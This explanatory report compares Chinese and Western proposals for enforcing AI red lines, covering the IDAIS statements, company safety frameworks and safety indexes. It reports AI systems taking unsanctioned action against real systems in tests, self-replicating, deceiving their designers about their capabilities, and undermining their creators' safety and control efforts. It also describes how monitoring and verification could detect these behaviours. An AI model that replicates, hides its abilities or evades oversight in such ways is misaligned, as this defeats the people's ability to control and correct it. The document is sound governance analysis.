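# How AI Red Lines Could Be Enforced: Chinese and Western Proposals Compared

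## What is an AI red line, and what does enforcing one involve?

An AI red line is a limit, with no exceptions, on what an AI system may do or what a developer may build or release. Two common examples are that AI systems should never copy themselves without human permission and should never help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction. Most safety rules allow a tolerable amount of risk in exchange for a benefit, whereas a red line applies regardless of the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

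The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some of the behaviour that worries people has begun to appear in tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

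Since 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed the same short list of limits. There is much less agreement on who should check whether a model has crossed one and what should happen to its developer if it has.

### Limits on use, behaviour and ability

*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that applications, capabilities and behaviours can all be unacceptable everywhere. For biological weapons, a limit on applications forbids people to use an AI system to help with them. A limit on behaviours requires the system to refuse such help, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. A limit on capabilities is stricter and forbids developers to build or release a model that is able to help. The stricter limit is useful because someone may find a way around a model's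 refusals.

The World Economic Forum (2025) observes that authorities can police limits on how people use AI much as they police other human conduct, by penalising violations afterwards. This can work because people can foresee punishment and their violations leave evidence.

Fines do not deter AI systems, so limits on their behaviour have to work through the people who design them. The World Economic Forum expects a mixture of design requirements beforehand and penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would go further and have developers show before deployment, with high confidence, that their systems will comply. It compares these limits to the safeguards against a meltdown in a nuclear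 plant, and argues that liability and even criminal penalties come too late if the harm is an irreversible loss of human control.

A model can cross a red line on ability before it has done anything to investigate, so only a test can reveal what it could do. Testers therefore look for early-warning thresholds, which are measured levels of capability showing that a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model that succeeds at a test task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

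Schwab and colleagues mapped existing rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union and the United Kingdom. They found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement mostly has to wait until harm occurs. Most of the limits that Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on, however, concern what a system can do.

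### The Beijing statement

The best-known joint list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Four people convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to IDAIS, the series is supported by the Safe AI Forum, which takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

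The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, as the forum's partner. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its Chinese title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", does not mention red lines. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. Besides the scientists they included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, some UK government officials, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They proposed five red lines and described the list as open to additions:

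- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons assistance: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
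- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The wording of each red line affects how it can be enforced. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a model is able to do, so a developer could breach them just by building the model. The line on power seeking limits how a model behaves. The weapons line concerns how much a model adds to a person's ability, which testers can gauge by comparing how people perform with and without the model. The deception line also helps keep the other tests reliable, because a reassuring result on replication or weapons is weak evidence if the model can hide its abilities.

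Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave much to judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", which companies and governments often use to describe help with biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right danger but gives no number that an inspector could apply consistently. The essay on the OECD's site raises the question of whether giving a persuasive answer or gathering computing resources for a harmless task would count as seeking power. It describes replication as easier to define, because copying involves identifiable actions.

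### From rule to consequence

Enforcing a red line requires a rule, a way to detect a breach, someone with authority to decide that a breach has occurred, and a consequence. These four parts make up the enforcement chain, and if any is missing, the others achieve little. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, proposed a similar scheme to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He asked them to define concrete red lines, test continuously for early warnings, and prepare responses that would follow when a model passed a threshold. He did not specify who would declare that a model had passed it.

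Suppose a developer's own testers find, a few weeks before release, that a new model can copy itself to outside servers. In a closed environment with mock servers, the model obtains login details, rents a machine, transfers its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and starts a working copy. This case is hypothetical, but something like it may soon happen. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned in October 2026 that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on small devices. According to the summary in The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, could already replicate but struggled to complete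 the whole process.

Enforcing a red line first requires a rule. Under the Beijing wording, a model that shows in a test that it can replicate itself is already in breach, because the limit is on ability. But "no AI system should" places the duty on a machine, and no court can enforce that. An enforceable version would name the developer and the forbidden step, such as releasing a model that has shown it can replicate itself in a specified test.

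Detection is only half complete at this point, because the testers know the result but nobody outside the company does. The developer stands to lose months of sales by reporting it, so an outside authority will learn of it only if the law requires a report, independent testers have access to the model, or an employee speaks up. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil society organisations complained that companies at present "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Some people inside the industry doubt that outsiders could do much better. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one frontier lab researcher, asked about red lines for autonomous AI research, thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were keeping to the rules. Other interviewees feared that enforcement would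 require unjustifiable surveillance.

Someone then has to decide. The developer may argue that the mock servers were easier to break into than real ones, or that safeguards in the released version will stop the model from trying. Either argument could be right, so it matters who decides. If the company's management does, it is judging its own case as a launch date approaches. A public body can take over only where the law gives it the power, which the law seldom does. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings.

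The consequence could be a ban on release, or an order to restrict who may run the model inside the company. Tse suggested more safety research, further assurances and human oversight until the developer has proved the system safe. These measures work best while the developer still controls the model. Once copies are running on other people's machines, fining the developer does not remove them. Anthropic said such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down". Every step of enforcement therefore has to happen before release, and arguably before the company uses the model internally.

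A bare declaration supplies a rule, often without saying who must follow it, but no means of detecting a breach, deciding whether one has occurred or responding to it. The Beijing signatories recognized this and added a short "roadmap" for these later steps. They asked states to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which would help with detection. They put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations met global standards, as judged by an international audit, which would have been a real consequence. In Venice later in 2024, IDAIS scientists asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that they would stay within such red lines. In Shanghai in 2025, they asked for an international body to help with verification, meaning checks that let one party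 confirm another's claims without relying on trust. Each of these steps requires a government to act, and the signatories could not commit any government to do so.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

Scientists can say with some credibility what is dangerous and whether a test for it would work. They can also take their concerns to people with power. On the second day in Beijing the group presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and by IDAIS's own account the officials were enthusiastic. People from Zhipu and ByteDance signed the statement, but as AI Safety in China pointed out at the time, it contained no binding requirements, so the companies were not committing themselves to any concrete safety measure. Some unofficial dialogues are closer to government. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes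 one between American and Chinese security experts whose work helps inform official talks, but its members too can only advise.

Campaign groups gather support and set deadlines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The only way it can put pressure on a government that does nothing is to embarrass it.

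Unlike scientists and campaigners, companies control the models and can halt their own releases at any time. At the Seoul summit, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it wants, and some people in the industry seem to want something firmer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

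Standards bodies are less visible, but they can write a procedure for deciding whether a word like "substantially" applies, so that different laboratories decide in the same way. One such body is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which drafts European standards for AI and whose chair signed the Venice statement. These bodies' standards are generally voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory.

Only governments can compel an unwilling developer to comply, and what governments sign is not always binding. Ten days after the Beijing meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI that the United States had introduced and China had co-sponsored. It included provisions on testing but created no legal obligations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September 2026, carried the names of 22 leaders and ministers,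 including the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. No American, Chinese or British leader was on the list that day, and the appeal has no legal force. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

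Most red-line texts that carry both Chinese and Western names therefore come from scientists and bind no state. The clearest exception is a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It limits only how the two governments use AI, and would not apply to a company whose model had learned to copy itself. Presidents Trump and Xi reached no formal agreement on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line between the two countries (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

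## How did the Venice statement propose to enforce red lines?

The Beijing signatories had drawn red lines but left only a short roadmap for enforcing them. Six months later, in early September 2024, many of the same scientists met in Venice. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the meeting focused on mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing lines, and policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the latter part. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a researcher at Anthropic and an official from Singapore's technology regulator.

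Under the Venice statement, each state would first make an authority responsible for detecting and responding to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These authorities would then coordinate a global contingency plan. In the longer term, states would build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. The signatories wrote almost nothing about this regime. Most of the text covers three nearer-term steps: emergency preparedness agreements between states, a Safety Assurance Framework for developers, and independent research into verification.

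### Emergency preparedness agreements

States would make these agreements in advance, whether they expected advanced AI in two years or in twenty. An international body would bring the national AI safety authorities together. The first IDAIS statement, from October 2023, had asked only for "an international coordination process", as quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

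The body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, namely model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories did not define these terms. On an ordinary reading, registration lets an authority know that a model exists, and disclosure what the developer has learned about it. A tripwire is an event or test result, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. If the response were not also agreed in advance, an official with an alarming test result would have to negotiate with foreign governments during the emergency. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and regularly update a list of verified practices.

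At first the body would mostly host discussion. It would also help states develop and audit their AI safety regulations, so the audits would examine governments' rules rather than companies' models. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in Noema, the magazine he edits, gives a slightly different wording that includes the phrase "eventual auditing", which would postpone the audits. Later the body could set standards and use verification methods to check whether states were applying the Safety Assurance Framework at home.

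The only penalty the signatories named, which they had already suggested in Beijing, was to make market access conditional on compliance with global standards. They wrote that the methods could be "mutually enforced", which suggests that states would penalise one another and that the body would have no sanctions of its own. They called the body an "initial coordination mechanism", and in this form it would be closer to a standing conference than an inspectorate.

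### The Safety Assurance Framework

Under the framework, developers would have to convince their national authorities that nothing they build or release will cross red lines like those agreed in Beijing. The authorities would not have to prove that a model was dangerous.

The evidence a developer must provide depends on early-warning thresholds. Most models would fall below them and need only limited testing, while the rest would need much stronger and more expensive assurance. The signatories presented this as an extension of responsible scaling policies, in which companies voluntarily tie stricter safeguards to measured capabilities. The main change is that developers would submit the evidence to a public authority.

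Above a threshold, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The signatories wanted more than test results because they thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. IDAIS's text describes the case as "a quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community. The version that Gardels printed requires it to show a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way. Both standards are demanding, and whether anyone can meet them for a frontier model is a separate question. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case would also cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for what.

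The framework distinguishes between what states "should" and "could" do. They "should" require developers to test regularly and undergo independent audits before deployment, with auditors given enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developers' claims. They "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. This optional clause comes closest to licensing, which forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. In a state that left the clause out, a developer would still have to give the authority a safety case, but it is unclear whether anyone could block a release because they found the case unconvincing.

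The Venice statement is also somewhat loose about timing. The short version of its framework calls for a safety case before deployment, while the approval clause also covers further training. For the Beijing statement's limits on capability, the check before further training is the one that matters, because a model can breach those limits before its release.

The signatories thought that advanced systems would need checks after release as well as before, because these systems will interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested continuous automated assessment, central databases of incidents, and reports of where critical systems have come to rely on AI. They also proposed run-time checks, which test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold and shut the model down safely if they do not. For example, if a safety case assumed that a model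 had no internet access, a run-time check could stop the model when somebody connected it.

Finally, national frameworks could differ, but states would work towards recognising one another's. A developer whose model had passed in one country would then not have to start again in another. Developers could respond by taking their models to the most lenient authority. This is presumably why the signatories also asked for frameworks to be "commensurable", or similar enough to compare.

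### The verification funds

Most of these measures depend on checking claims that developers and governments have reasons to distort. The signatories therefore proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for methods of checking claims without exposing private data or trade secrets. States would first use these methods to confirm developers' test results and check that the safeguards described in a safety case were in place. Later, states might use them to check one another's compliance and declarations of large training runs.

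IDAIS's own text sets the target at "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending. The often-cited figure of a third comes from the text that Gardels printed. The difference matters because almost any sum could pass as significant, while it would be obvious if governments missed a target of a third. Neither version gives a date or specifies how the cost would be shared.

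The two passages on funding in IDAIS's text also name different funders. In one, governments and philanthropists fund the research to keep it independent. The other adds corporations, whose claims the research is supposed to test.

### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a company is training a model in one country and hopes to sell it in another, and both countries have adopted the Venice proposals. They have set an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it breaks into a mock company network without human help. The company, the threshold and what follows are invented.

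The company would first register the model with its national authority. The signatories did not say how large a model must be to require registration, how early the company must register it, or what happens if the company doesn't.

Halfway through training, the company's testers find that the model can break into the mock network. Outside auditors inspect the records and agree. Under the framework, developers do the testing and auditors check it, so this step works only if the company ran a good test. The model is now over the threshold, but the statement does not say who should declare this, and it does not require training to stop in the meantime. If the two states have also made this result a tripwire, they begin their agreed response. The statement gives no example of such a response.

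The company next writes a safety case, arguing that the finished model will refuse to attack real systems and that identity checks will keep criminals from using it. If the home state has adopted the optional approval clause, independent experts decide whether training may continue. The statement doesn't specify who appoints these experts, who tells them how certain they must be, or who hears the company's appeal if they refuse. If they approve, the second country's authority may accept their decision, but the statement has no procedure for settling the disagreement if the authority has doubts.

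Suppose that a few months after release, a customer connects the model to tools that the safety case did not cover, and the model damages a bank's systems. A run-time check ought to shut the model down. If the check fails, the home authority would report the incident to its counterparts and use its contingency plan. The statement does not explicitly give the authority the power to order a recall, and a recall would achieve little if the company had published the model's weights.

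The home authority might also do nothing, perhaps because the company is a national champion. Other states could then close their markets, but only after someone had found that the home state was breaking the rules. The international body is the obvious candidate to make that finding, but the Venice statement gives it no procedure for doing so. The statement is fairly detailed about how to detect a breach but much vaguer about who decides that one has occurred and what happens next.

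### What the Shanghai statement changed

The next dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three demands. Governments should require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should design systems to be safe from the start.

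The first two Shanghai demands keep the core of the Venice statement, and work on safe design is much more prominent. The three headline demands omit registration, tripwires, market access and the verification funds. The body's headline job also became more technical, changing from ensuring that states adopted minimum measures to coordinating on standards and verification.

The red lines themselves also changed, though less obviously. Most of the Beijing lines limited what a system is able to do, whereas the Shanghai lines cover actions that AI must never take. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the Shanghai lines as "behavioral". A limit on behaviour is easier for a developer to accept, since a model may keep a dangerous ability as long as it does not use it. It is also harder to enforce in time, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a lack of ability. The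 signatories themselves gave a reason to worry about this, warning that some current systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noticed the change of tone from earlier statements, which had placed such risks largely in the future.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories with slightly closer ties to the Chinese state than before, including two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute. Concordia AI considers CAICT important in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. An adviser to the American developer xAI and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun also signed the statement.

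### Objections, and what the signatories have answered

The Venice signatories have come closest to answering criticisms of the Venice statement in the statement from their fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026. It deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, so it only partly answers those criticisms. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four IDAIS conveners signed it, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

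One criticism of the Venice statement is that it makes nearly everything depend on thresholds but does not set any. In London, the signatories asked governments and developers to set cyber thresholds jointly. A model that crossed one would face testing before deployment and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This is firmer than the Venice statement about the consequences, but it also gives no numbers.

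Leaving out fixed numbers can reasonably be defended. As the London text points out, frontier systems went in two years from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A test that looked demanding in September 2024 might have been useless by 2026. This rapid progress is a weaker excuse for leaving out any procedure for choosing the numbers.

Some signatories' institutions have gone further. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. According to Concordia AI, a companion report then checked 18 leading models against them. It is therefore possible to write down thresholds and test models against them, but the framework is a set of non-binding guidelines for developers.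 Getting governments to agree on the same thresholds would be harder. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong thinks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere can determine which capabilities to test and what evidence to require, but calls it naive to expect verification to remove politics completely.

The Venice text does not say where the international body would sit, which states would belong, how they would vote or who would pay. The Shanghai text repeats the request for a body, but the London text does not propose one. It calls on leading AI jurisdictions to build their own capacity to evaluate models and to arrange with each other to share information about threats. For biology, it suggests tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the most worrying systems "so consequential judgements are not left to developers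 alone". The signatories did not explain why they left out an international body. They may have wanted measures that could start within months, since they expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

The hardest case is a state that refuses to take part. Closing markets might work on a small country whose developers depend on exports. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which have huge home markets and most of the leading developers. It would also do little to control open-weight models, which anyone can download, because there may be no sale to block. This is a practical concern because President Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN in September 2026, and no plan for frontier models can work well without the United States.

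The London signatories relied on states' self-interest. They described AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors as a common threat, and wrote that leading jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility to coordinate. This is a good argument for sharing warnings about criminals but a weaker one for letting foreigners judge one's own most advanced models, which the London text does not propose. The text also does not mention market access, so a state that refused to cooperate would face no penalty, whereas the penalty under the Venice statement might not hurt it.

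It may be unfair to expect scientists to solve the enforcement problem. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and credits them with influencing several arms control treaties. But governments negotiated the enforcement clauses of those treaties. The comparison is broadly fair, and it implies that governments would also have to supply the enforcement powers missing from the Venice statement.

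### What governments have taken up

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, as saying after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang did not name any particular rule. Several governments have since adopted ideas that resemble parts of the Venice plan, but this does not prove that the plan influenced them, since many of these ideas were circulating before the meeting.

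China has taken up the language of emergency preparedness. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, included emergency response, a framework for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI cautioned that the conference, not the central government, had issued the plan, and that no public document named a body to carry it out. At the 2026 conference, President Xi himself called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). His call broadly resembles the Venice proposal, though he did not commit China to outside audits.

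The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testing bodies, resembles the proposed meeting of national authorities. Its members can agree on methods, as in their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which encourages collaboration and calls for members to adapt their methods as AI systems evolve. China was not among the network's founders.

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a group of internationally connected policy entrepreneurs who wanted a Chinese body able to join global discussions. An official has confirmed that it has government support, but it is a coalition of institutions, not a regulator, so it could represent China in a Venice-style body more easily than it could make commitments on China's behalf. In July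 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Its three announced goals were innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance, a much broader role than verifying red lines.

The European Union has come closest to the Safety Assurance Framework. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to a process for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and recognise the importance of cooperating with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models. As in the Venice proposal, developers give their evidence to a public authority. Signing the code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act backs it.

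Singapore has been the most active of these governments on funding. It convened scientists in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research that keeps pace with capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). No government appears to have promised anything near a third of AI research spending. Nor does any appear to have made access to its market depend on another state's compliance with global red lines. Governments would first have to agree on those red lines.

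## How far can developers be left to certify themselves?

Governments have not agreed on red lines, and for now developers mostly judge their own models. Under self-certification, a developer declares, based on its own evidence, that its model stays within agreed limits. The same company sets the threshold, tests the model, decides whether the model has crossed it and chooses how to respond.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a then unreleased model, might have this ability. After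 more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

A model like this comes close to crossing the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI treated the threshold as a reason to add safeguards, not to give up the model. Most company thresholds work this way, so they are more like early-warning thresholds than red lines.

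### What developers have promised

The most international set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Besides the big American developers, the sixteen signatories included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they measure risk and, in the wording of Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, "not to develop or deploy AI models if associated risks cannot be mitigated". No authority can enforce these promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists them as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

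The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and at least two of the sixteen companies have not kept it. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published one by the summer of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Frontier safety frameworks began in 2023 with METR, an American organisation that evaluates models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks, most of them American and none Chinese. As first conceived, a framework could contain something very like a red line. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes a threshold at which developers would "pause AI progress and reassess how to make the system safe". In current frameworks, companies mostly promise stronger safeguards at each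 threshold and decide for themselves whether to pause.

It is often unclear who inside a company could insist on a pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to have safety frameworks, which gives regulators a basis for intervening.

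Chinese developers have made separate promises through the AI Industry Alliance, which works with the state-affiliated institute CAICT. Seventeen companies signed its safety commitments in December 2024, and Concordia AI counted 22 signatories when the alliance updated the text in July 2025. They agree to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The update added a promise to "strengthen the assessment of risks related to the abuse of AI systems". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), this may refer to preventing catastrophic misuse. But the commitments define no thresholds, so they include no promise about what a company will do if it reaches one. CAICT and the alliance have published 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the practices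 too generic to reveal much about any one company.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is much more specific. It calls its early-warning thresholds yellow lines. The laboratory's *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had presented this idea as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names two public benchmarks to test for it.

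*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of leading models against these lines. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. These results are from July 2025, when models were far weaker than Astra. The tests went a little beyond self-certification, because the laboratory applied its written thresholds to other organisations' models. However, neither publisher can make a developer follow the framework.

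Z.ai has since helped to write a companion framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adopts the lines from the July 2026 version of the Shanghai framework and recommends "suspension of release" whenever a model crosses a red line, until the developer has evaluated it again. It recommends more caution with open models than with closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights and a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. It therefore advises developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of an open model by retraining it, and to treat a lower level of ability as dangerous than they would in a closed model.

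Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that includes how well society could withstand the harm. This is sound advice, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion, because the same ability could be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. They also leave open who is responsible if someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

### Have companies kept their promises?

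The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most recent broad comparison of Western and Chinese developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell, an IDAIS convener, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. The highest possible score was 4.3, an A+.

| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
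|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (US-owned) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The index is better evidence about what companies disclose than about how safely they behave. The institute could not verify the companies' claims and assumed that official reports were truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering counted as an indicator. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Such an endorsement is closer to an opinion than a safety practice. Chinese companies tend to publish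 less about their safety work, so the method may count against them, although the institute gave the panel a guide to Chinese regulation. None of the three Chinese companies had published its own framework, and the institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their leadership on safety.

The panel found that almost no company had a properly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, which is the subject of the Beijing red line on weapons. OpenAI said that outsiders had finished testing its model only after it had been in broad use inside the company.

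The panel was most critical of companies that had rewritten their promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing alone if its safeguards fell behind, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also weakened its own. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer summed up the common position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

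OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who welcomed the update overall but thought OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". A researcher at RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be handling persuasion through its usage rules. Three months after the revision, the Shanghai laboratory put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion. A model could therefore set off a warning under the Chinese framework for an ability that OpenAI's framework no longer covered.

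Companies have also been slow to let outsiders test their models. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to allow testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

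The best evidence for self-certification also comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff had seen it behave in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. They wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

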